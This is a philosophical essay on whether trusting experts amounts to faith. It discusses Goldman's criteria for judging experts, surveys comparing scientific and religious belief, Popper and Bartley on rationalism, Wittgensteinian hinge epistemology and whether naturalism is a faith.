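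Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, and that this makes it rational for the layperson to believe it too. But he denies that the layperson has any evidence for the claim. He says the case for it is no stronger after the layperson learns of the expert's evidence than it was before. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but holds that a layperson can have evidence for the claim.

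Almassi seems to be right. A nurse can learn from a thermometer that a patient has a fever, even if she doesn't know how it works. The reading is evidence because it would probably have been different if the patient had been well. A physicist's announcement is evidence for the same reason, provided that physicists would probably not have made it if the particle did not exist. The announcement adds nothing for the very few people who have already examined all the data.

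Hardwig also asks whether someone can know that a quark is a fundamental particle without understanding what that means. Readers of the New York Times have a similar problem with the Higgs. Most of them probably believe only that physicists have found a particle connected with why other particles have mass. That is much less than a physicist believes, and it needs less evidence.

### How can a layperson judge an expert?

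Hardwig thought that laypeople can check experts only by asking other experts, which leaves them still dependent on experts. In a later paper he called laypeople's trust in experts blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could have grounds for trusting one expert more than another. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

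Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. A layperson can judge some of them without already knowing the right answers, because some claims that only an expert can assess today will be easy for anyone to assess later. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which anyone there could check on the day by looking at the sky. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can infer that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. They can then give some credit to the students she trains and the colleagues she recommends.

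Agreement is harder to use. Suppose an expert, Xavier, endorses 90% of the true claims put to him and 30% of the false ones. His endorsement is then three times as probable if a claim is true as if it is false. How much a second endorsement adds depends on how the second expert, Yolanda, reached her opinion. If H is the claim, and X and Y stand for endorsements by Xavier and Yolanda, the likelihood ratio for both together is

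[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The table shows what this means for someone who began with a credence of 0.5.

| How Yolanda forms her opinion | Her contribution | Combined ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She repeats whatever Xavier says | 1 / 1 = 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| She follows Xavier 80% of the time, whether or not he is right | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
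| She checks his reasoning, and agrees 95% of the time when he is right and 50% when he is wrong | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.85 |
| She does her own research and is as reliable as he is | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 9 | 0.90 |

The second row is surprising because Yolanda's agreement is worthless as evidence even though she departs from Xavier's opinion a fifth of the time. Her agreement doesn't depend on whether he is right, so a thousand colleagues like her would add nothing. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group who rely on the same leader. The two teams that found the Higgs fall somewhere between the last two rows, because they used different detectors and analysed their own data but shared an accelerator and a theory.

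Interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't show that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies might mostly fund studies of drugs that already look promising. But a patient who reads a favourable report can reasonably ask who funded it.

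Arguments are the least useful of Goldman's sources. A layperson who cannot follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He admits that a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more. His verdict on the five sources is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

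### What if nobody checks?

Coyne argues that the public's trust in experts is not faith in authority, because other scientists have continuously vetted those experts. A commenter on Sarewitz's column added that anyone who doubts the Higgs could learn the mathematics, though it might take decades. But a check provides evidence only if someone does it, and most people will never learn the mathematics or look up an expert's record or funding.

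But people don't have to check a claim themselves if they have reason to think that others do. Suppose that if a famous claim in physics were false, there would be an 80% chance that rival physicists would have exposed it by now and that the news would have reached a newspaper reader. Her hearing nothing is then five times as probable if the claim is true (probability 1) as if it is false (0.2). If nobody were checking, hearing nothing would be equally probable either way, so it would tell her nothing. Coyne is therefore right that vetting matters, but it supports her belief only if she has some idea that it happens. It also supports some beliefs more than others. Hardwig notes that scientists don't repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems fishy, so an obscure result may go unchallenged for years because nobody cares.

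Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes a more serious objection to Goldman. He agrees that the criteria pick out reliable experts, but argues that laypeople cannot apply them where they most need to, in long-running public disputes. People who deny human-caused climate change can find scientists with excellent credentials who agree with them. They say that the majority agrees because of groupthink, and a layperson cannot judge whether climate scientists are independent enough without knowing how much those scientists ought to rely on each other. They also say that climate scientists have a financial interest, since their salaries may depend on grants. They even dispute the temperature record, so laypeople cannot use it to check the scientists' track record.

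Levy concludes that people use the criteria only to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts her national academy of sciences will trust the experts it recommends, while someone who trusts a think tank that rejects mainstream climate science will trust different experts. Both check credentials, and the one who ends up with true beliefs does so because she started by trusting the right people.

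Even track records can be harder to check than Goldman suggests. In Levy's example, a driver whose mechanic replaces her brake pads can tell that the new pads work but not whether she needed them. Similarly, a patient who takes penicillin for strep throat can tell that her throat got better, but most sore throats get better within about a week anyway, so she would need a comparison group to know what the drug contributed. Recovering after treatment convinces many people that their doctor is right, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

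Levy's argument is convincing about disputes in which one side has worked hard to look like the other. It is less convincing about the Higgs, because no rival body of physicists says that CERN found nothing, and Levy accepts that a consensus is usually a strong reason to believe experts. He still wants laypeople to rely on expertise, but he thinks societies should try to give them better sources to trust instead of asking each person to work out which sources are good.

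His argument also leaves open where trust comes from. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to, and that this entitlement doesn't rest on experience. If so, trust in experts begins with an assumption that nobody has proved. Goldman suggests that a small child might instead learn to trust from experience. She hears adults talk about the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that it is there and that they are looking at it. She may learn from many such cases that people usually know what they are talking about. Even early trust would then rest on induction, though she would need much more evidence to justify trusting physicists about particles.

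### How do people hold the two kinds of belief?

These arguments concern what a layperson could have good reason to believe, but psychologists have also studied the reasons people actually give. In 2013 Andrew Shtulman compared college students' beliefs in scientific things, such as genes, with their beliefs in supernatural ones, such as ghosts. The students were much more confident in their scientific beliefs and thought that more people shared them. But they were only slightly more likely to justify those beliefs with evidence, or to say what would change their minds. Their confidence in both kinds of belief rose with how widely they thought others agreed, and did not depend on whether they could cite any evidence. Sarewitz could fairly cite these students in support of his view. But many had probably heard more evidence than they could recall when asked, and relying on agreement is not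 unreasonable when the people who agree have looked into the matter.

Children show a similar pattern. Paul Harris and colleagues reported in 2006 that children aged four to eight were sure that germs and oxygen exist, though they had never seen either. Later research, described in Van Leeuwen's *Two Concepts of Belief Strength* (2022), found that even in religious societies such as the United States and Iran, children and adults were generally less confident that God, angels and other religious beings exist than that germs and oxygen do. Hardly any of the children could have tested for either, so their confidence must have come largely from other people. Children may be more confident about germs because adults mention them in passing, as a reason to wash hands, but announce that they "believe in" God, from which a child can infer that some people don't.

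Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022), in *Varieties of Ignorance*, asked more directly about faith. They recruited 506 American adults online, 37% of them Christian and 29% atheist. Each participant tried to name a scientific belief and a religious or spiritual belief that they held without knowing much about how or why it was true. They then rated statements about each belief from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The analysis covered 431 scientific beliefs and 274 religious ones.

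| Statement | Scientific beliefs compared with religious beliefs |
|---|---|
| People can test or verify this belief (three items) | 3.4 points higher |
| The how and why are worth investigating (three items) | 1.8 points higher |
| The how and why are beyond human comprehension | 3.8 points lower |
| People shouldn't try to answer how and why | 2.1 points lower |
| "I hold this belief on faith" | 2.4 points lower |

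These are large gaps on a scale whose ends are only six points apart. They were about the same among the 205 people who named both a scientific and a religious belief, so they don't arise just because religious people answered one set of questions and atheists the other. When people were asked how and why their belief was true, they also most often chose "it's unknown to me" for a scientific belief and "it's a mystery" for a religious one. The words "to me" suggest that somebody else knows, or could find out, which is how people talk when they rely on experts.

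The study covered only Americans who take online surveys, and "faith" is a religious word in ordinary English, so some respondents may have been following that usage instead of examining their reasons. Someone who says that others can test her belief may also be wrong, or may not know how they would do it. The ratings still show that most respondents don't see themselves as holding scientific beliefs on faith. People who called the explanation of a scientific belief a mystery were about half a point more inclined to say they held the belief on faith, but that difference was not significant among those who had named beliefs of both kinds.

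Davoodi and Lombrozo also describe earlier experiments. In one, Americans read about a character who meets a new claim and either looks for evidence or doesn't. They judged characters who looked for evidence to be more committed to science but, when the claim was religious, less committed to religion. Many people evidently share Buchak's view that faith involves acting without looking further, even if Dormandy's Job shows that religious people need not accept it. In another experiment, believers reported stronger religious conviction after reading that nobody could ever prove or disprove God's existence than after reading that somebody eventually would.

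### Rowers before a race

Some people turn to science for comfort. In *Scientific faith*, Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate their agreement with ten statements about science, such as "Science is the most valuable part of human culture", from 1 to 6. They surveyed 52 rowers less than an hour before a race and 48 at a training session. The rowers about to race were more stressed and agreed more with the statements, averaging 4.03 against 3.54. In a second experiment, 31 people wrote about their own death and 29 wrote about dental pain. Those who wrote about death averaged 3.94 and the others 3.41.

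Thinking about death gives no one evidence that science is valuable or reliable. So if the effect is real, some people's enthusiasm for science is influenced by something other than evidence, as critics say religious belief is. But the evidence for the effect is modest. The rowers were not randomly assigned to race or train, and Farias and colleagues mention that those about to race might have been thinking about the science behind their training. The second experiment had only 60 participants and a p-value of 0.024, and many findings of that strength have failed to replicate. Nearly all the participants were secular, and neither experiment tested whether believing in science made anyone calmer.

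In *An Evaluation of the Belief in Science Scale*, Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2019) criticised the questionnaire as psychometrically underdeveloped, because researchers had used it widely without checking its structure. They analysed answers from two samples, of 686 and 534 people. The ten items seemed to measure a single attitude, though one of the four measures of how well this one-attitude model fitted was marginal.

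A questionnaire can measure one thing consistently without that thing being faith, and the wording of this questionnaire matters more than its statistics. None of its ten statements is a scientific claim. They include "The scientific method is the only reliable path to knowledge" and "All the tasks human beings face are soluble by science", and no experiment has established either. Someone who strongly agrees with both may well be going beyond the evidence. But nothing in the study suggests that nervous rowers become more confident in specific scientific findings, such as that penicillin kills streptococcus.

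### Sure of it, or attached to it?

Van Leeuwen thinks questionnaires of this kind mix up how confident a person is that a claim is true with how far the claim forms part of her social identity. He imagines Johan, a young Afrikaner who often tells people that his late father opposed apartheid. The claim matters a great deal to Johan's identity, but he privately suspects his father made it up. Johan is also certain that Istanbul used to be called Constantinople, but doesn't care about it at all. If a survey asked him how strongly he agreed with each claim, he might give both the top score.

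In a 2014 paper, Van Leeuwen argued that religious "credence", by which he doesn't mean a probability, is a different attitude from factual belief. According to him, a factual belief guides what people do in every setting where it is relevant, and gives way to evidence. Someone who believes that a bridge has collapsed will avoid driving onto it every day of the week. A religious credence prescribes how people ought to behave, leaves them free to elaborate on it, depends on special authorities, and doesn't give way to contrary evidence in the usual way. On this view, people give up a religious credence mainly because they fall out with the group or its leaders.

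His main evidence comes from anthropologists who spent time with the Vineyard, an American evangelical church whose members learn to hear God's voice in their thoughts. Members joke that what they took for the Holy Spirit may have been the burrito they had for lunch. One said of his religion, "I don't believe it. But I'm sticking with it." That remark fits Van Leeuwen's theory very well, but the joke does not. People who wonder whether a feeling came from God or from lunch are treating its source as a question of fact. They can doubt that God spoke to them on a particular day without doubting that he exists.

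The philosopher Neil Levy, who criticized Goldman's criteria, had also challenged Van Leeuwen's theory in 2017, arguing that ordinary factual beliefs are also active in some settings and not others, depending on how intuitive they are and how easily they come to mind. For example, someone who learned at school that a hammer and a feather fall equally fast in a vacuum may still expect the hammer to land first if she has to answer quickly, yet she doesn't have a special, non-factual attitude to physics. Van Leeuwen replied that Levy had misunderstood his notion of factual belief.

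Talmont-Kaminski (2016) offers rain dances as a counterexample in a commentary with the same title as Van Leeuwen's paper, *Religious credence is not factual belief*. People perform rain dances to make it rain, infer from their beliefs how to perform them, and can see whether it rains. He also objects that Van Leeuwen never showed that the features on his list usually occur together, which would require measuring them across many beliefs and several cultures. And the threat of divine punishment can make people behave better only if they think the punishment might really come.

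Talmont-Kaminski explains the difference between scientific and religious belief by how people check claims. They can ask whether a claim is plausible or whether its source is trustworthy. Blind review makes scientists look at content, because they don't know whose work they are judging, while the idea of the sacred directs attention to the source. This account seems better than Van Leeuwen's, and it explains why Sarewitz's comparison is tempting. A newspaper reader who believes in the Higgs boson is judging the source, just as a churchgoer does, but the two sources reached their conclusions in different ways.

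Van Leeuwen's distinction is still useful because it also applies to science. Someone can put up a sign saying she believes in science mainly to show which side she is on. Her trust may then depend on her friends rather than on scientists' record, even if everything she believes is true.

Identity may also affect surveys of trust in science. Freiling, Cacciatore and McKasy (2025), in *Religious values and confidence in science*, analysed two samples representing American adults. People who saw science and religion as conflicting had less confidence in science, while those who thought religion supports protecting the planet had more. Average confidence in the first sample, of 2,596 people in 2017, was 7.2 out of 10. But the questions were about whether science and technology make life healthier and easier and create opportunities, and a person can agree with that while rejecting evolution.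 The measure of conflict was equally indirect. It was based on whether people agreed that religion is always right when it disagrees with science, and someone could agree while thinking that the two never disagree.

Freiling and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey in which half of Americans said science and religion mostly conflict. Less religious people were more likely to say so. Across 140 countries, 29% of people said science had ever disagreed with the teachings of their religion, compared with 57% in North America. Most religious people apparently don't have to choose which source to trust, or don't feel that they do.

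### When does trust become faith?

In an online reply to his critics, Sarewitz wrote that trust is "basically a synonym" for faith. He agreed that trusting scientists could be called rational, but said that trusting a priest could be at least as rational. He argued that people have a strong rational basis for trusting what priests say if those priests bring families together, feed the poor and give sensible advice.

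They do have good reason to trust such a priest's advice, and probably his account of what his church teaches, which he has studied. But running a good soup kitchen is not evidence that he knows whether there is life after death. To trust him on that, people would need some reason to think that he, or the tradition he relies on, is in a position to know. Many Christians think the testimony of those who said they saw Jesus alive after his execution gives them such a reason, and historians can argue about how good that testimony is. Goldman's kind of track record is harder to find. The theologian John Hick pointed out that an afterlife would settle the question for those who reached it, but they could not report back.

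The same limit applies to scientists. Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds, and people had excellent reason to trust him about them. In the 1970s he began to claim that large doses of vitamin C help patients with cancer. His record was still some evidence for this claim, but weaker evidence than a good trial. The Mayo Clinic then ran trials in which patients took large doses by mouth, and found no benefit. A reader who lowered her credence in Pauling's claim from 0.6 to 0.1 after the trials had relied on an expert reasonably. One who had been certain from the start had believed beyond her evidence, and if she kept believing because Pauling was a genius, she was also resisting the evidence against his claim.

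Trust is therefore always faith in the sense of relying on a person or institution, but whether it is faith in any other sense depends on what makes someone trust more or less. For example, two people who trust physicists but can't follow the mathematics might have read in September 2011 that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. One might have noticed that the physicists were asking others to look for a mistake, and kept an open mind. The other might have told everyone that Einstein was wrong, which is more than the physicists themselves believed.

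People can reasonably trust an expert without checking that expert's record. A patient who has never looked up her doctor's record may still know that doctors need licences and can lose them, and that her neighbours would talk if his patients kept getting worse. If she would change doctors on learning that he had lost his licence, her trust depends on that knowledge, even if she has never put it into words. If she would stay because he had always been kind to her, her trust is like that of Mitchell's partisan, who would not test the stranger.

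## Does relying on reason and evidence at all require faith?

A patient might trust her doctor because he has a licence. If someone asked why she trusts the board that issued it, she might reply that reporters would have exposed a corrupt board by now, but then she would have to say why she believes that. Every answer can be questioned in turn, and the same is true of the reasons a physicist gives.

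### Where do reasons stop?

The German philosopher Hans Albert described three ways a chain of reasons can go. It can go on forever, come back to a claim already used, or stop at a claim that has no reason behind it. Albert thought that none of these justifies anything, because nobody can finish an endless series of reasons, a circle assumes what it is supposed to prove, and stopping is dogmatic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces this argument to the ancient sceptic Agrippa.

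He was too harsh about stopping. A man with a headache can't give any further reason for believing that his head hurts, but nobody would call him dogmatic. However, the man can't conclude much from beliefs like this alone. To conclude that aspirin will help, he has to rely on his memory, his eyes and induction, and any defence of these seems to use them, as Hume found with induction.

William Bartley, an American student of Popper's, noticed that defenders of religion were basing an argument on this, which philosophers call the *tu quoque*, or "you too", argument. In Bartley's version, quoted in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (Cíntora, 2024), everyone logically has to make some irrational commitment, so a Christian, or anyone else, has a right to whatever commitment he pleases, and therefore nobody has a right to criticize him for it.

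The second step doesn't follow from the first. Everyone has to start from some assumption, but that doesn't make all starting assumptions equally good. Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, similarly argues that if people need an unproved assumption to get reasoning started, it has to be one that can start it, and "Superman exists" can't. A Christian who uses the argument against an atheist also can no longer criticize an astrologer or a rival sect, because the same argument protects them. And he is relying on reason himself, since he offers premises in the hope that his listener will accept a conclusion.

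### Popper's faith in reason

Popper accepted something close to the first step. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he considered the rule that people should discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience can support, and asked what supports the rule itself. An argument for it will persuade only people who already care about arguments, so by its own standard the rule should be discarded. Cíntora gives Clifford's principle about insufficient evidence as an example of such a rule. Clifford's story of the shipowner is an argument for the principle, but it would not persuade a reader who didn't think arguments mattered.

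Popper concluded that people become rationalists through a decision or a habit, which he called "an irrational faith in reason". He still thought rationalism was the right choice, for moral reasons. He wrote that people who rely on emotion and passion instead will end up settling their disputes by violence.

Taliga (2026), in *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism*, points out that Popper later softened a nearby passage. The first edition based rationalism on "an irrational decision", while later editions mention an "(at least tentative) act of faith". Popper's follower David Miller (2007), in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, calls "faith" an unfortunate term for an attitude that Popper summed up as "I may be wrong, and you may be right". That attitude involves little resistance to counter-evidence.

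Popper's argument does show that arguments can't persuade someone who rejects all arguments, but this limit on persuasion is no criticism of arguments themselves. It is also hard to find anyone who has made the decision Popper describes. Agassi thought that reasoning, like seeing, is partly innate, so people need to improve it more than defend it. He proposed treating rationalism as a working hypothesis that people adopt because it helps them think things through. That seems closer to what scientists do than an act of faith does, though a working hypothesis is still an assumption.

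### Can a rationalist question everything?

Bartley thought Popper had conceded too much. Popper looked for a justification of rationalism, found none, and concluded that accepting it required faith. But if being rational means holding one's views open to criticism, a rationalist doesn't need a justification. She can hold all her views open to criticism, including the view that she should do so. Then no one has to make a dogmatic commitment, and the "you too" argument fails because it assumes that everyone must.

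This proposal seemed to undermine itself, as Bartley came to see after the philosopher John Post criticized it. Consider two claims:

(A) Every position is open to criticism.

(B) Claim A is open to criticism.

Suppose that all positions are open to criticism (A). Since A is itself a position, it follows that A is open to criticism (B). Anyone who showed that B is false would also show that A is false. But showing that A is false is a way of criticizing A, which would make B true. So nobody can show that B is false. B is therefore a position that is not open to criticism, which means A is false.

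Taliga's solution, first published in 2022, is that the argument misreads "open to criticism". The argument works only if the phrase means "can be shown to be false". A would then imply that every position can be refuted, including that 2 + 2 = 4, which is absurd whatever we think of B. Taliga instead calls a position criticizable if people can work out its consequences and check whether these conflict with something they value, such as truth. People can examine B this way and find nothing wrong with it.

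Cíntora agrees that this removes the paradox, but he thinks it allows too many beliefs. He imagines a creationist who answers each piece of evidence against Genesis with a new excuse. If we object to the excuses, the creationist says that his method allows them because agreement with the Bible comes first. By the creationist's own standards, his belief has survived severe criticism.

In a 2026 paper, Taliga calls this "fake criticism", because the creationist is only trying to save his belief. He says real criticism requires values such as fairness to opponents and a willingness to be wrong. He admits that he cannot justify these values, so the creationist could reply "you too". But few creationists really have different values. Most of them would leave without buying if a car dealer explained away every fault with a new excuse, so we can object to their excuses about fossils by the same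 standard.

Logic is a harder case. Cíntora says that nobody can criticize the use of argument without circularity, since the critic would have to argue. Miller replies that it is circular to use a rule to defend itself, but not to use it to refute itself. Suppose someone reasons by the rule that if most As are Bs, and this is an A, then this is a B. Most doctors are over 30, and most people at a certain party are under 30. Ann is a doctor at the party, so by this rule she is both over 30 and under 30. This contradiction refutes the rule, even though we used the rule to derive it.

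Miller is right about rules like this one. But we rejected the rule because it led to a contradiction, and it is difficult to see how anyone could criticize the principle that contradictions are never true. People who gave up that principle could find a contradiction in their views without changing them. Bartley himself thought that critical argument has some "absolute presupposition" of this kind.

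Bartley's reply also leaves Salmon's objection to Popper unanswered, because a rationalist who has reasons only to reject claims has no reason to expect a medicine to work. In Miller's example, aspirin works for a headache 99% of the time, and mackerel and marmalade macaroons work 2% of the time. Miller admits to "grave doubts" about his own explanation of why someone with a headache should choose the aspirin. Bartley has shown that people can expect the aspirin to work without being dogmatic, but not that they have any grounds for expecting it to.

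### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein offered another account of where reasons stop. In the last eighteen months of his life, before his death in 1951, he wrote the notes that became *On Certainty*. One of his targets was G. E. Moore, who had claimed to prove that there is an external world by holding up his two hands. Wittgenstein thought that, in normal circumstances, people don't have evidence that they have hands in the way they have evidence about streptococcus. Someone who looked down to check would be trusting her eyes, and she is no surer of her eyes than of her hands. If she saw nothing there, she would wonder what was wrong with her eyesight. (It would be different if she had just woken up in hospital after an explosion, as Pritchard (2022), in *Quasi-fideism and epistemic relativism*, points out.)

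Wittgenstein thought that checking anything requires taking other things for granted, even for someone with time to check everything: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." A microbiologist counting colonies can wonder whether someone contaminated the dish, but if she also wondered whether dishes vanish whenever she leaves the room, she could learn nothing from her count. Hinges resemble Hare's bliks in that checking depends on them, but some hinges can change. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein was sure that nobody had ever been to the moon, and two men walked on it in 1969, the year the book was published.

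Philosophers who accept that there are hinges disagree about what entitles people to them. Duncan Pritchard thinks people have no such entitlement and don't need one. In his view, we absorb hinges from the people around us as we learn to do things. For example, people teach a child to wash her hands without teaching her that she has them. Pritchard calls hinges "arational", meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable. They express a general certainty that one isn't wrong about practically everything, and nobody could weigh reasons without this certainty.

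Pritchard extends this to religion and calls his view quasi-fideism. Fideism is the view that religious belief doesn't rest on reasons. Pritchard applies this only to a believer's most basic convictions, so reasons can still count for or against her other religious beliefs. He argues that if ordinary beliefs also depend on groundless commitments, it is unfair to object to religion because religious beliefs do too. Critics such as Bagheri Noaparast (2025), in *God Unhinged?*, take "God exists" as the example of a religious hinge. But Pritchard (2025), in *Religious Hinge Commitments and Ideology*, says a person could coolly accept that God exists because of an argument from physics, without being religious. His own example is "God loves me and wants what is best for me".

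Coliva (2025), in *Against Quasi-Fideism*, objects that it would be "like magic" for hinge commitments to make other beliefs rational if they have nothing to do with rationality themselves. She gives the example of an ancient Roman brought up to be certain that the stars influence human affairs. If any deep enough commitment could make other beliefs rational, he could rationally predict the outcome of a war from the positions of the planets.

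The British philosopher Crispin Wright proposed in 2004 that people are entitled to trust some things without evidence. Suppose an investigation would be pointless unless a certain assumption were true. Wright says the investigator is entitled to the assumption if she has no sufficient reason to doubt it, and if any attempt to support it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure. The microbiologist could have her eyes tested before counting her colonies, but then she would be trusting the optician's eyes, or her own ears when he read out the result. Wright's account explains why it is sensible for her to trust her eyes and get on with counting, but it doesn't make them any more likely to be reliable. In that respect it is much like Reichenbach's reason for betting on induction.

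Coliva divides hinges into two kinds. Some, such as "There are physical objects", are like the rules of a game. Kicking a ball between two posts is a goal only if people are playing football. Similarly, seeming to see a cup is a reason to believe there is a cup only for someone who assumes that such experiences come from physical objects. Coliva concludes that these hinges are part of being rational, although no evidence supports them. Hinges of the second kind, such as "The earth is a globe", have so much evidence behind them that people have stopped testing them and use them to test other things. If a new instrument implied that the earth was flat, we would conclude that the instrument was faulty. But strong enough evidence could reopen the question, as it did for the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

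The second kind are just very well-supported beliefs, so they involve no faith. The first kind faces the objection BonJour made to Strawson's defence of induction. Even if trusting our senses is part of what "rational" means, we can still ask whether it leads to the truth. Nobody can prove that it does, so Coliva's view, like Wright's and Pritchard's, leaves an assumption that cannot be proved.

### Is God like the external world?

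Even if scientists and believers both rely on groundless commitments, Coliva thinks the commitments are too different for the comparison to hold. A woman who stops believing that God loves her may grieve, lose friends and find the world a stranger place, but she can still look for her keys, follow a recipe or run a clinical trial. She couldn't do any of these things if she stopped trusting her memory and senses altogether. For Coliva, losing a religious hinge is an "existential blow", but it doesn't take away a person's ability to form beliefs from evidence.

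Pritchard accepts that the two kinds of commitment also differ in how many people share them. In his 2022 paper, he says that being certain of one's own name is practically a test of sanity, whereas reasonable people often disagree about God, even when they grew up in the same community. In *Religious Hinge Commitments and Ideology*, he adds that doubting God's care may once have seemed insane in some places, but clearly doesn't now.

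Pritchard answers that the difference looks larger from outside. An unbeliever can treat a believer's religion as one mistake among many true beliefs, but the religion runs through the believer's whole life, so she can't separate it from the rest of what she believes. He compares this with Wittgenstein's story of a country where everyone is certain that they visit the moon in their dreams. We can understand how people brought up there might think so, though we couldn't seriously suppose that we had been to the moon ourselves.

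This shows how much a conviction can matter to a person, but political convictions can matter just as much. In *The God That Failed* (1949), Arthur Koestler and five other writers described losing their belief in communism. Pritchard denies that political convictions are hinges. If he is right, a conviction isn't a hinge just because losing it causes upheaval. And many people who lose their religion do separate it from their other beliefs, since they go on trusting their eyes.

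George Berkeley, an eighteenth-century bishop, offers a better case for the comparison. He denied that physical objects exist independently of any mind, and held that what we call objects are ideas that God keeps in order. He still tried tar-water, made by soaking pine tar in water, as a medicine, and published a book recommending it. Coliva is therefore probably wrong that inquiry requires a belief in physical objects as she understands them. Inquiry seems to need only experience that is orderly enough to learn from, and Berkeley thought God supplied that order. But he argued for God's role instead of assuming it without grounds, and his atheist neighbours could have tested tar-water just as well.

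Religious believers rely on memory, perception and induction like everyone else. A believer who also treats God's love as a hinge therefore has a commitment that an unbeliever doesn't share. That commitment may still be true and reasonable. She may have good evidence for it, or God may have given her a special way of knowing it, as Plantinga holds. But she can't defend it just by saying that everyone has to take something for granted.

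Pritchard also thinks that hinges can change, though not in direct response to evidence. If trips to the moon became common, people would gradually stop being certain that they had never been there. A believer's other views may likewise shift until her religious certainty no longer fits them. Yet he says that someone who gave up her basic convictions at the first apparent counter-evidence would never really have had faith. Dormandy's Job, who wants to worship God only if God is just, shows that a religious person can respond to evidence more directly than Pritchard describes.

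### Is naturalism a faith?

Religious believers and atheists can equally accept the scientific claim that penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls. The claim that nothing exists beyond what science can find is a philosophical one, called naturalism, though philosophers also use that word for milder views. A scientist who holds it adds to the commitments that everyone shares, as a religious believer does.

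No experiment could establish naturalism. The astronomer Arthur Eddington told a story about a man who studies sea life using a net with two-inch holes. After many catches, the man announces that no sea creature is less than two inches long. When someone objects, he replies that anything his net can't catch isn't a fish. Scientists likewise find only what their methods can detect, whether or not anything else exists.

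The rule that people should believe only what science can establish undermines itself, because science hasn't established that rule. Naturalism is a different claim and could still be true. Coliva says that Wittgenstein had no objection to science and valued a religious outlook as a counter to scientism, the view that only scientific questions are legitimate. For example, a believer and an unbeliever can agree about what caused the universe, but only the believer goes on to ask what it is for.

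Naturalists do have some evidence. People once blamed gods or demons for lightning, epilepsy and plague, and scientists have found natural causes for all three. This is strong evidence against gods who throw lightning, but much weaker evidence against a God who works through regular laws, because someone who believes in such a God would also expect lightning to have a natural cause.

Some philosophers, including John Hick and Terence Penelhum, have argued that the evidence as a whole fits theism and naturalism equally well. One reason to think so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that equally able and honest philosophers have long disagreed about God. If Hick and Penelhum are right, firm belief in God goes beyond the evidence, and so does firm belief that nothing exists beyond nature. A naturalist who builds her life on her view would then be making a venture of faith.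 William James summed up the position of people who refuse to decide as "Better risk loss of truth than chance of error", and no evidence shows that they should prefer that risk to the opposite one.

Long disagreement shows that the evidence isn't conclusive, but the evidence can still favor one side. Suppose a naturalist has weighed the arguments and has a credence of 0.8 that there is no God. She can live as if there were none without believing anything beyond her evidence, much as a doctor can give penicillin when she thinks it will probably work. If the naturalist is instead certain that there is no God and that science could discover everything that exists, it is hard to see what evidence could justify that certainty.

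Antony Flew gave a different reply in his 1972 article "The Presumption of Atheism". He used "atheist" for anyone who doesn't believe in God, whether or not they believe that there is no God. He argued that the debate should start from this position, with the burden of proof on the believer, just as a criminal trial presumes the defendant innocent. On his view, anyone who claims to know something needs grounds for it, but an atheist in this sense makes no venture and needs no grounds, because she hasn't asserted anything.

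Flew's reply works for someone who merely lacks belief. It doesn't help a naturalist who says that nothing exists beyond what science can find, because she is making a claim and has her own burden of proof. The comparison with a trial also brings back James's question of which mistake is worse. Courts presume innocence largely because they think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Clifford would have said that it is likewise worse to believe in a God who doesn't exist than to fail to believe in one who does, but James disagreed. Evidence about whether God exists can't settle that disagreement.

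Flew had said that his presumption was only a starting point, and he eventually moved from it. In 2004, at 81, he announced that he had come to believe in a God who takes no part in human affairs. One of his reasons was the complexity of DNA. Many biologists thought this was a poor reason, but they and Flew were now arguing about the evidence.
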